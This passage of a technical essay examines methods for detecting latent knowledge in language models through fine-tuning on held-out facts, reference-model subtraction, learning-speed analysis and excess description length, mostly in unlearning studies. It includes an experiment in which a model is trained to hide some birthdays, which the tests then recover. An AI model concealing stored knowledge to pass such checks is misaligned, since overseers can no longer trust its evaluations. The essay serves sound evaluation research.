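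RTT also depends on the effect of training on T carrying over to V, which might not happen if a model hides each fact separately. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by training birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, freezing those layers, and then training only the second half to unlearn some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays the model was meant to hide and stayed at 82% on the rest. RTT raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%, so it can work even when a model has to hide some facts but not others of the same kind.

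### Chance and the choice of settings

A test on 157 questions is fairly noisy. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 4 percentage points for $p = 0.5$ and $n = 157$. A 95% interval is then about 8 points either way. Deeb and Roger ran each test twice with different choices of V and averaged the results, which narrows the interval to about 5.5 points. A tester could go further and let each of the five parts serve as V in turn. All 785 questions would then count, and the standard error would fall below 2 points, at the cost of five training runs.

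Choosing the training settings by their accuracy on V creates a subtler problem. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (how far each update moves the weights) and trained for six epochs (passes through the training data) with each. They measured accuracy on V after every epoch and kept the highest of the 36 scores from each test. This is reasonable insofar as they want to know what the best attack could achieve, but the scores are noisy, so the highest one partly reflects luck.

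A model that only guesses among four options has a true accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of 3.5 points on 157 questions. If its 36 scores were independent, the highest would average about 32%, a bias of about 7 points. The real bias must be smaller, because the model gives mostly the same answers in neighbouring epochs. As a check on Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%. Much of that 6-point excess over chance could come from picking the best score, so it gives little reason to suspect a leak.

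Choosing the settings on a separate set of questions, as with the prompt, avoids this bias. With five parts of 157 facts each, three could be used for training, one for choosing the learning rate and stopping point, and one for the final score. This leaves 471 training facts instead of 628, which seems a small loss.

### Subtracting what training alone contributes

An unlearning study has the original model to compare with. Someone who wants to know whether an ordinary model has latent knowledge has no such benchmark, and needs a reference model to show how much the training adds by itself. Suppose the target model rises from 40% to 80% on the river questions after fine-tuning. The reference model has never encountered these rivers but gets 25% by naming large lakes nearby. After the same fine-tuning it gets 35%. The estimate of latent knowledge is

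$$(80-40)-(35-25) = 30 \text{ points}.$$

The 10 points the reference gained presumably came from better guessing, or from hints in the training data that the tester missed. The remaining 30 points are measured from zero-shot scores. To correct the performance gap in the same way, the tester should measure both models' gains from their best prompted scores. If five examples in the prompt raise the target to 55% and the reference to 28%, the corrected gap is $(80-55)-(35-28) = 18$ points.

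Each of these estimates combines four noisy scores. With 157 questions and independent errors, the standard error of the 30-point remainder would be about 7 points, though testing both models on the same questions probably reduces it somewhat. An error that size is too small to explain a remainder of 30 points, but it could easily explain a remainder of 10.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models to see whether forgotten names of fictional authors would come back. They gave the same training to a control model that had never seen those authors. The control produced none of the names at any of the five points they checked, so there was nothing to subtract from the unlearned models' scores, and every name those models recovered must already have been in their weights.

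The calculation assumes that training alone would have added as much to the target as it added to the reference. This assumption can fail, for example, if the target is more capable. It may learn during training that the rivers in one province share a lake, while the reference misses the pattern, and the subtraction then wrongly counts the pattern as latent knowledge. The two models should therefore be as similar as possible in size and general ability.

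Damage to the target can break the assumption too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes an unlearning attempt that left the open model Zephyr-7B-β with only 26% accuracy on general questions. Fine-tuning then raised its score on the supposedly forgotten material by 17 points, and its accuracy on general questions to 55%. The training had partly repaired a broken model, which can be mistaken for recovering knowledge, and an undamaged reference would have had nothing to repair. The researchers found only this one case, but measuring accuracy on unrelated questions before and after training is an easy way to check for the problem.

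Different starting scores are a more common difficulty. A 10-point gain from 25% is not obviously equivalent to a 10-point gain from 40%. Subtracting 10 points from the target's gain, which leaves 30, assumes that it is. We could instead assume that training corrects the same share of wrong answers in both models. Training corrected 10 of the reference's 75 wrong answers, so training alone would have added 8 points to the target, leaving 32. If we assume that training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both models, 28 points are left. These results are close, but the choice of assumption would matter if the reference had risen to 60%, because the three assumptions would then leave 5, 12 and 5 points respectively.

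Xiao and colleagues show how starting scores can mislead. On cybersecurity questions, retraining raised one unlearned model's score from 20.2% to 37.2% and another's from 31.7% to 43.3%, so the first gained more but ended lower. When comparing methods, they therefore also pick versions of the models with nearly equal scores before retraining.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) matches target and reference more closely than most studies can. Zhou used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and invented facts. In one run the model learned a given fact, and in another it saw the same name and answer equally often but never together. Each fact appeared in both conditions, so the two groups contained identical material. Zhou then trained both models on thousands of unrelated facts until much of the difference in their answers had faded, retrained them on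 the original facts, and compared how much each gained.

Unlike RTT, this test trains the model on the facts it measures, so the reference also improves a lot and only the difference is informative. During the first few updates, the odds of a correct answer typically grew about 19% more for facts the model had once learned. However, the odds for these facts started about 50% higher, and this head start might explain the larger gain. Zhou estimated the difference for facts with no head start and still found an advantage in every fit, though some of these estimates may be extrapolations.

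Another approach is to remove the head start. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model that knew Korean to imitate one that had only seen English, until the two gave almost the same outputs. They then trained both models on Korean, and the model that had known Korean still learned it much faster.

Most real models have no twin that lacks only the facts being tested. Developers can produce one by filtering the pretraining text, but that takes a lot of resources. An easier but partial substitute is to fine-tune the same model in the same way and test it on *invented* rivers with plausible answers. The model cannot have stored anything about these rivers, so any gain on them comes from format or guesswork. This test would miss gains from learning a real pattern, such as the province with one lake, because invented rivers don't follow it.

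### Sentence structure and topic

The training questions must be independent of the test questions, but they should also be good at bringing out stored facts. Questions about the same subject would be the natural choice, and an earlier benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this. In its tests of fine-tuning on texts of high, medium and low relevance, the more relevant texts restored more unlearned material.

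Yoon and colleagues noticed that the texts also differed in length. BLUR had trained for one epoch on each, so longer texts led to more updates to the weights. When they gave every text the same number of updates and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. For questions about Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

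They then compared topic and sentence structure directly. Their material was TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, which they had Llama 2 7B unlearn for ten of the authors. The test questions asked for the full name of an author born in a certain place on a certain date. One training set asked other things about the *same* authors, such as their genres or awards. The other asked for full names in the same way as the test, but of *different* authors. The researchers measured how similar two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ are by

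$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other and $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same structure and 0.23 for the set with the same authors.

The set with the same structure worked far better under all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, it restored 80% of the names after 23 updates, while the set about the same authors restored none after 47. Yoon and colleagues explain that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing that leads up to a name, and training on the same phrasing brought it back. When they supplied that phrasing, "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City … is", the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

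A test with facts from pretraining supports the same conclusion. After the model had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning it on passages about the books had little effect on its scores, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Fine-tuning it on questions of the same form about other fiction, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes raised the scores to or above their original level.

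However, these comparisons vary more than sentence structure. In TOFU, the set with the same structure trains the model to go from a description to a name, as the test requires, whereas the set about the same authors gives the name and asks for a detail. The reversal curse might therefore explain part of the difference in results. In the Harry Potter test, one set consists of questions and the other of prose.

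A third experiment was meant to separate similarity to the forgotten text from similarity to the test questions. After unlearning a passage about the enzyme ACE, the model recovered more from a nonsense version of that passage than from nonsense questions in the test's format. But the nonsense passage, unlike the nonsense questions, still contained the name ACE, and the test had only five questions.

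The topic of the training samples does seem to matter in some cases. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a small number of samples related to the unlearned material restored it fully, while unrelated samples failed. But a shared topic is evidently not necessary, since the same paper found that training on dangerous biology also restored knowledge about cybersecurity, and the training and test questions in Deeb and Roger's MMLU test came from different categories.

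The training questions should have the same form as the test questions. If the test asks what body of water a river flows into, the training questions should ask the same thing about other rivers, rather than which towns lie on them. It is uncertain how well this carries over to ordinary models, because the evidence comes from small models in which unlearning had blocked particular phrasings, and an ordinary model may fail to produce a fact for different reasons. Using the same form also gives the model more practice with the format, so the prompted baseline should use that form too.

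### The remaining choices

The training facts should be ones the model already knows well, because training on little-known facts can hide the knowledge the tester is looking for. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on different selections of true facts. Training on little-known facts made factual accuracy on other questions 5–10% worse, while training on a selection of better-known facts worked as well as training on the full set, or better. They attribute this to a model trained on facts it has barely stored learning to ignore the name in the question and give a generic plausible answer. On the river questions, such a model would name the largest lake in the region every time.

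Training on facts the model already knows well also makes the result easier to interpret. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorts the training facts into those the model knew well beforehand and those it didn't know. Better performance on the known facts reflects practice with the task, while better performance on the unknown ones means that the model has learned new facts, which somewhat degrades its existing knowledge. A tester who trains only on known facts can keep new ones almost entirely out of the training. But the tester must draw the test questions at random *before* selecting the known facts, or all the well-known facts will end up in the training set and only the hard ones will be left for the test.

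Including some facts that the model fails to give could be useful. RTT works on unlearned models by training them on such facts, and training only on answers the model already gives easily may do less to make other stored facts accessible. In an ordinary model, however, the tester cannot tell which of the failed facts are stored. It may be worth running the test both with and without failed facts in the training set.

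When the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts, training on 600 examples is as safe as training on 20, apart from small leaks that add up. The usual reason to keep the number small is that each extra example risks teaching an answer, but this applies when a tester trains on the facts to be measured. The main drawback of a larger training set is that it leaves fewer facts for testing. Out of 785 facts, training on 628 leaves 157 for testing, whereas an even split would leave about 392 and reduce the standard error at 50% accuracy from 4 points to 2.5.

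The tester also has to decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Low-rank training, usually called LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It uses far fewer computing resources, and Yoon and colleagues found that it recovered forgotten names faster and more completely than full fine-tuning. However, they used a learning rate 50 times higher for it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training fewer weights. Deeb and Roger mention a defence against fine-tuning that fails against low-rank methods. Since either method could succeed where the other fails, a tester who finds nothing with one should try the other before concluding that the knowledge is absent.

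The right number of epochs varies widely. Deeb and Roger trained for 6, while Xiao and colleagues trained for 30 on Years and 100 on the WMDP questions. More training gives stored facts more time to emerge, but it can also damage them. Yoon and colleagues saw recovery peak partway through training and then decline, so a single score at the end can miss the peak. The highest score from any one epoch is partly luck, so Xiao and colleagues average accuracy over several neighbouring epochs and report the highest average.

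The last choice is the format of the answers. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they need a correction for chance and can allow shortcuts unrelated to the facts. With open questions, a model that lacks the facts usually scores near zero, as with the names of the fictional authors, but someone has to decide whether "Lake Geneva" and "Lac Léman" are the same answer. For multiple-choice tests, the part of each example that the model learns to predict also matters. Deeb and Roger trained on the letter of the correct option alone, on the letter with the answer, and on the whole question with both. Training on the whole question recovered the most hidden information.

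## Reading how fast a model learns each fact

Testing the model after every epoch shows when it first answers each question correctly. An early correct answer is stronger evidence that the model had already stored the fact if the fine-tuning data leaves that fact out. Suppose a tester has questions about 400 rivers and fine-tunes the model on 300 of them. The model sees those 300 answers repeatedly, so learning them quickly is at most indirect evidence that it had already stored them. If it starts to answer questions about the other 100 correctly, it is recalling facts that fine-tuning didn't teach it, as long as guessing and leaks can't explain the answers.

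### Learning curves in 2019

An early version of this idea measured learning speed in training examples instead of epochs. In *oLMpics* (2019), Talmor, Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, early language models that fill in a missing word, on eight reasoning tasks. In one, the model had to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence about two people's ages. After a zero-shot test, they fine-tuned the models on sets that grew from 62 examples to about 4,000 and plotted accuracy on new examples against the size of the set. For most tasks they trained only the last layers. They assumed that a model whose representations already suit a task needs only a few examples to adapt to odd phrasing. To compare curves, they averaged the accuracy along each one, giving the smallest sets the most weight. This average is roughly related to excess description length.

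On some tasks the curve alone would have been misleading. When the models had to choose among words such as "never" and "always", for instance to state whether rhinoceroses have fur, RoBERTa-large rose from 14% zero-shot to 55%. The training examples could account for the whole rise, without any elicitation of latent knowledge, because a baseline with ready-made word vectors but no language-model pretraining reached 56%.

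In another control, Talmor and colleagues removed the language from the age questions, leaving two numbers with a gap between them, and replaced the answers with "ya" and "blah". RoBERTa-large had scored 98% zero-shot on the full sentences, but it did no better than chance on the reduced version, even with training. One version of BERT rose from 70% to 100% on the full sentences. Its learning curve without language was only about 15 points lower on average, so it had probably learned part of the task during fine-tuning.

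Learning speed might be a cleaner signal of latent knowledge for arbitrary facts than for skills like comparing numbers, because a few thousand examples can teach such a skill but can't teach a rule for arbitrary facts.

### Eight hundred medical terms

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked such facts individually. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 800 terms paired with their identifiers, such as ataxia with HP:0001251, from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease. They trained for 20 epochs, showed the model each fact in five wordings per epoch, and recorded when its most probable answer for each fact first became correct.

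Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was right. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so a model guessing evenly among them would have only about a 0.3% chance of a hit in 50 tries. A hit is therefore decent evidence of latent knowledge, although a model might not guess evenly and might keep repeating a few familiar identifiers. A miss is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because 50 tries will more often than not miss an answer that has a 1% probability. The group "without latent knowledge" may therefore include terms for which the model had latent knowledge that sampling didn't find.

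The model gave 22 correct identifiers (2.8%) at the start and had learned 71.9% of the pairs by epoch 20. Facts with latent knowledge took 2.9 epochs on average, and the others took 11.4. The 11.4 average probably includes the facts the model never learned, each counted as taking 20 epochs. If so, the facts in that group that it did learn took about 8 epochs on average.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi analysed these times using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to describe how long patients live after a treatment. Here, the survival curve $S(t)$ is the share of facts the model has not learned after $t$ epochs, so $1-S(t)$ is the share it has learned. A fact counts as learned from the first correct answer, even if the model later gets it wrong, so 71.9% may be somewhat higher than the model's final accuracy.

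The hazard is the chance that the model learns a fact in the next epoch, given that it hasn't learned it yet:

$$h_t = \frac{\text{facts first answered correctly in epoch } t}{\text{facts not yet answered correctly before epoch } t}.$$

A hazard ratio compares this chance between two groups of facts. Suppose the chance is 10% per epoch in one group and 26% in the other, a ratio of 2.6. After 5 epochs the model has learned 41% of the first group and 78% of the second, but after 20 epochs it has learned 88% and nearly 100%. A large difference in learning speed can therefore leave only a small difference in how much of each group the model has learned by the end of training.

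For latent knowledge, the paper's text gives a hazard ratio of 2.6 and its table gives 2.72, with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 3.73. The discrepancy is small compared with the interval. A bigger problem is that a single ratio describes the whole run only if it stays constant, and the researchers' own tests rejected this proportional-hazards assumption. The model learned facts with latent knowledge fastest in epoch 2, at 21.1% of the group per epoch, and had stopped by epoch 10, when almost none were left to learn. It learned the others fastest in epoch 4, at 9.7%, and was still learning them at epoch 20. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi therefore treat the ratio as an average over training.

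They also call latent knowledge the strongest predictor of speed, but the ratios behind that ranking aren't directly comparable. The 2.72 compares facts with and without latent knowledge. The ratio for the number of disease annotations, a rough indicator of how often a term appeared in pretraining, is 2.42, but it compares terms only one standard deviation apart. For two standard deviations it would be 2.42², or about 5.9. The annotation effect remains after adjusting for latent knowledge, so it may reflect traces of knowledge that didn't show up in 50 samples. Or the model may have known the term and the identifier separately and only had to link them. Zhou's paired runs controlled for this, but this study did not.

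Whether the model had learned a fact by the end of training is very weak evidence of whether it had latent knowledge of that fact beforehand. By epoch 20 it had learned 98.4% of the facts with detected latent knowledge and 69.7% of the rest. (The paper's discussion gives 100% and 60%, which doesn't match its results.) Together with the overall rate of 71.9%, these figures imply that only about 60 facts had detected latent knowledge. So of the roughly 560 facts the model learned, about 500 had no detected latent knowledge. If a tester took learning by epoch 20 as a sign of latent knowledge, about nine in ten of those inferences would be right only if the model had latent knowledge that went undetected.

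An earlier cut-off would help, but not enough. Suppose that by epoch 3 the model had learned 70% of the 60 facts with detected latent knowledge and 15% of the other 720 or so. These percentages are invented, but they fit the reported averages reasonably well. The model would then have learned 42 facts from the first group and about 108 from the second, so most of the facts it learned early would still lack detected latent knowledge.

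### Pairs left out of training

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested held-out facts using the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do. They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 400 others, of which it could already identify 21 correctly. It gave the correct identifier for only 22 of the remaining 379 (5.8%) at any point in 20 epochs. The 71.9% comes from a different catalogue, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that most of what the model learned about the medical terms came from being trained on those terms.

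Latent knowledge was a much better predictor here, with a hazard ratio of 13.67, though the interval is wide (4.4 to 42.6) because there were only 22 gains. Sampling had found latent knowledge for about 40 of the held-out terms, and hardly any of the others showed gains. Fine-tuning therefore brought out at most about half of the facts that 50 samples had already found, so sampling was the more sensitive test in this experiment.

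Even the 5.8% figure leaves out losses. Of the 43 trained and held-out pairs the model knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at some later epoch. Losses were much more common among the held-out terms. A tester who compared only the accuracy on all 400 held-out terms before and after training might have seen almost no change.

The training data may be part of the cause. At the start, the model could answer only 22 of the 400 training questions, so nearly all of the training consisted of facts it didn't know.

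### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted questions about people, places and works by how well a version of Google's PaLM 2 could answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of four solved examples. For each set they took the most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions. The last column below shows its accuracy on held-out questions when the training set had the natural mix of categories and the researchers stopped training at the best epoch.

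| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Held-out accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.8% |

WeaklyKnown facts are the closest to latent knowledge as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi define it, and training on other facts brought out about one in seven of them. It brought out almost none of the Unknown facts, which suggests that the sorting was mostly correct. This does not prove that the model lacked the Unknown facts, since *Inside-Out* found some facts that a thousand samples had missed.

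The learning speeds were similar to those for the medical terms. When half of the training facts were Unknown, the model learned the known ones much faster. Its accuracy on separate questions was highest after 5–10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the Unknown ones. By epoch 50 it had learned all the facts, so the final training accuracy could not be used to tell the known ones from the Unknown ones.

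Gekhman and colleagues then related held-out accuracy to what the model had learned. If $k$ and $u$ are the known and Unknown facts it has learned, each as a share of the training set, the best-fitting line is

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u.$$

When half the training facts are known and half are Unknown, the fitted line predicts 40.6% accuracy once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. The fit is good ($R^2 = 0.86$), but the shares of known and Unknown facts learned both grow during training, so the correlation could mislead. A better test is to remove the Unknown facts from the training set. Doing so made almost no difference to accuracy at the best stopping point but a large difference after 50 epochs, so the harm came from learning these facts rather than from including them.

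In the extreme case, where the model trained only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Long training on unfamiliar facts can therefore hide even knowledge that was easily accessible. This may partly explain why so few of the held-out gene terms appeared, and why half of those that did had appeared by epoch 3.

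The best training set consisted of MaybeKnown facts, which the model gets right only some of the time. Training on them gave 69.9% accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown questions, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, and barely lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. A tester who follows the usual advice to train on familiar facts should probably include plenty of MaybeKnown ones.

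*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives a stronger reason for this. It repeated the experiment on open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models again learned known facts first, and held-out accuracy fell as they learned the unknown ones. In the smallest model it fell from 93% to about 78%, but it stayed stable when the training set contained only HighlyKnown facts.

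That last result applies to held-out facts that were HighlyKnown. On WeaklyKnown facts, training only on HighlyKnown ones lowered accuracy from about 15–17% to 4–5%. The starting accuracy of 15% is odd, because the model's most probable answer was never right for these facts during sorting, so the two measurements must have differed somehow. The researchers suggest that the model becomes tuned to facts it can retrieve easily. If so, the training set that seems safest could hide the facts a tester is looking for.

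Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) got similar results in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* using invented people, which let them control what the model knew. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about some of the people, including their birth years, majors and universities, and then fine-tuned it on questions about such facts. When every training fact of one type was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts lowered accuracy a lot if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same type. Keeping some familiar ones made the decline much more gradual. This is a reason to include some rivers the model already knows in the river test whenever the training set contains ones it doesn't.

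Dang and colleagues also found that the model attended less to the person's name after learning new facts. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' earlier explanation that such a model ignores the name and gives a generic answer.

### Relearning time and its missing baseline

Unlearning researchers also use speed as evidence. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearn time as the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the deleted data. A short relearn time suggests that some of the information survived.

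Measuring how fast a model learns a fact is close to Ebbinghaus' savings measure, but it lacks his baseline, the time the first learning took. No comparable figure exists for a fact from pretraining, so nobody can say whether three epochs is fast. A model that had never seen the fact might also need three. To call a fact "hidden" based on the number of steps, the tester has to know how long a model without it would take.

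The survey describes a measure that supplies this baseline, the Anamnesis Index. It divides one relearn time by another:

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{\text{relearn time of the unlearned model}}{\text{relearn time of a model retrained without the data}}.$$

A value near 1 means the unlearned model has no advantage over one that never saw the data, and a value well below 1 suggests that information remains. The index counts a model as recovered once its accuracy comes within a set margin of the original, because requiring an exact match can be misleading.

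*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies the same idea to held-out facts. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which are much smaller than language models and represent people, places and their relations as lists of numbers. The researchers further trained the unlearned model and a retrained one on the same data, which left out the deleted facts. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the correct answers. The retrained model also regained some of the deleted facts, because the remaining data made them easier to infer, so the unlearned model's rise counts as leakage only where it exceeds the retrained model's.

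Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 0.12 to 0.25 and the retrained model's from 0.10 to 0.16. The leakage is 0.13 − 0.06 = 0.07. If the original model scored 0.40, unlearning should have erased 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the leakage is about 23% of that. Without the retrained model, the full 0.13 rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Such a reference is usually too expensive for large language models, but the experiments by Zhou and by Lee and colleagues provided one for small models.

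The choice of relearning data also matters. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compares relearning from the forgotten data, from data the model was meant to keep, and from unrelated data. Only the last two can show that the model is recalling the forgotten facts rather than learning them again, and only if the data doesn't reveal those facts.

Speed may also be better evidence about a model as a whole than about any single fact in it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scored how accessible the forgotten knowledge still was in a range of unlearned models before retraining them. Models with higher scores needed fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70), but the scores did not predict *which* held-out facts would return. The paper's explanation is that retraining on a few facts reopens a pathway that all the facts share. The failure to predict individual facts may be specific to unlearned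 models, since sampling did help predict which gene terms an ordinary model would recover.

### Learning rate and batch size

Reference curves are only useful if both models train with the same settings. In the simplest form of training, each update changes the weights $w$ by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient averaged over a batch of examples and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient stays roughly constant, doubling the learning rate halves the number of updates needed to move the weights a given distance. The model then seems to learn every fact twice as fast, although it knew no more at the start.

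Batch size affects the number of updates in an epoch. With $N$ examples and batches of $B$, an epoch contains $N/B$ updates, so a fact that needs $m$ updates takes

$$\frac{mB}{N}\ \text{epochs}.$$

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained on 4,000 examples with a batch size of 32, which gives 125 updates per epoch. Facts with latent knowledge took 2.9 epochs to learn, or about 360 updates. With a batch size of 128 and the same learning rate, those 360 updates would take 11.6 epochs, almost exactly the average for facts without latent knowledge at the original batch size. They varied neither setting, so this is only a calculation, and the model might need somewhat fewer updates because larger batches give less noisy gradients. Still, a tester could easily mistake the effect of a larger batch for a lack of latent knowledge.

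Comparing how fast a model learns two groups of facts within a single run is safer, because a change in settings affects both groups. Gekhman and colleagues also tried learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and their conclusions held. Absolute speeds are much less meaningful, because they can depend on how researchers set up the training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* chose its learning rate partly by how long the model took to learn unknown facts, so the researchers partly determined that time themselves.

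Even an epoch isn't a standard unit. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study of medical terms, an epoch had 125 updates and included each fact five times, while in Gekhman and colleagues' study it had 48 updates and included each fact once. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also lowered the learning rate during training, so later epochs changed the weights less, which may explain some of the slow learning late in their run.

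The choice of which weights to train can matter even more. In the follow-up to Gekhman and colleagues' work, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts when the researchers trained all its weights. When they trained only the attention layers, it learned 1.0%, though it still answered 94.6% of the known ones. A tester who saw only the second run might conclude that new facts are nearly impossible to teach, and that any fact the model did learn must already have been stored in it.

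## Counting the information that fine-tuning had to supply

The number of training examples is a crude measure of how much training taught a model, because examples differ so much in how much information they contain. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Those 29 traces could still have taught the model a lot, because a reasoning trace includes every intermediate step and can run to thousands of tokens. If each trace had 5,000 tokens and the model learned just 0.1 bits from each token, the total would be 14,500 bits. The answers to 29 yes-or-no questions would supply at most 29 bits on average. A thousand examples can supply even less if the model could already predict nearly all of the answers.

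Epochs and updates are no better as units, because they depend on the learning rate and batch size. Donoway and colleagues instead propose excess description length (EDL), which is measured in bits.

### From loss to bits

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits to record that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, one with 1/8 costs 3 bits, and one with 0.9 costs only about 0.15 bits. This is the same quantity as the loss that fine-tuning minimizes, except that training software usually reports it in natural logarithms. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.69, converts it to bits.

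Donoway and colleagues explain the next step with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She wants Bob to end up with the same fine-tuned model she does, but sending him the weights could take billions of bits. So she sends the answers one at a time, each encoded with the model's current predictions. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. Later answers usually take fewer bits because the model has improved.

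With $x_i$ for a question, $y_i$ for its answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ for the weights after the first $i-1$ examples and $\ell$ for the loss in bits, the total cost of sending $n$ answers is

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\,x_i,y_i).$$

MDL stands for minimum description length. Only the first pass through the data counts, because the model must predict each answer before training on it. Alice and Bob can then train for more epochs without exchanging anything else.

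Some of this total had no lasting effect on the model. Even after training, the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, still needs an average of $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ bits for each new question of the same kind. EDL subtracts that amount for every training example:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

What is left is the information in the answers that made the model better at questions it had not seen.

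The idea has several predecessors. Yogatama and colleagues used this kind of code length in 2019 to measure how quickly a language model learns a new task, and Voita and Titov used it in 2020 to study what a model's internal representations contain. The closest relative is the surplus description length (SDL) that Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021. It subtracts the best loss that any model of the given type could reach, $L^*$, instead of the loss the trained model did reach. The two are related by

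$$\text{EDL} = \text{SDL} + n\,\big(L^* - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big),$$

so EDL is the smaller of the two unless training reaches the optimum. Its advantage is practical, since a tester can measure the final test loss but rarely knows the best possible one.

### Two training runs compared

Suppose a model trains on five examples, and its losses just before training on each are 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 bits. Its final test loss is 0.4. The five losses add up to 4.0 bits, so

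$$\text{EDL} = 4.0 - 5 \times 0.4 = 2.0 \text{ bits},$$

and 1.6 of those bits came from the first example. Another model trains on 1,000 examples with an average first-pass loss of 1.2 bits and reaches the same final loss:

$$\text{EDL} = 1{,}000 \times 1.2 - 1{,}000 \times 0.4 = 800 \text{ bits}.$$

If both models started at 2.0 bits per question, they improved equally, but the second needed 400 times as much information. Dividing each EDL by the improvement of 1.6 bits converts it to a number of examples. The first model learned as much as if it had stayed at its starting level for 1.25 examples and then jumped to its final level, and the second as if it had stayed there for 500. The first result is what one would expect from a model that already had the ability and only had to find out what the questions were asking for, while the second looks more like fine-tuning taught the model the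 ability.

This comparison depends on the two models reaching the same final loss. If the second run had ended with a test loss of 1.19, its EDL would have been only 10 bits, because the model would have learned almost nothing that carried over to new questions. A low EDL is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how much the model improved.

Short runs are noisy as well. If the loss varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the sum of five losses has a standard error of about 2.2 bits, which is larger than the result. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting such uncertainty, and a tester can reduce it by repeating a short run with different examples. In a long run, more of the uncertainty comes from the test set. With 157 test questions, the final loss has a standard error of about 0.08 bits, so multiplying the loss by 1,000 examples gives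 an error of about 80 bits.

### When EDL can be negative

A measure of absorbed information should not normally fall below zero. To see when it can, let $L(\theta)$ be a model's expected loss on a new question. When the model predicts answer $i$, it has not yet trained on that example, so its expected loss there is the same as on any other new question. Taking the average over possible training sets gives

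$$\mathbb{E}[\text{EDL}] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta_{i-1}) - L(\theta^*)\big].$$

Each term compares the model partway through training with the final model. If no update makes the model worse on average at new questions, the final model is at least as good as all the earlier ones, and no term can be negative. Donoway and colleagues call training that meets this condition population-monotonic. Even without this condition, the sum is non-negative if the final model is better than the *average* of the earlier ones. The main text of their preprint misprints two related formulas, but the proofs give them correctly.

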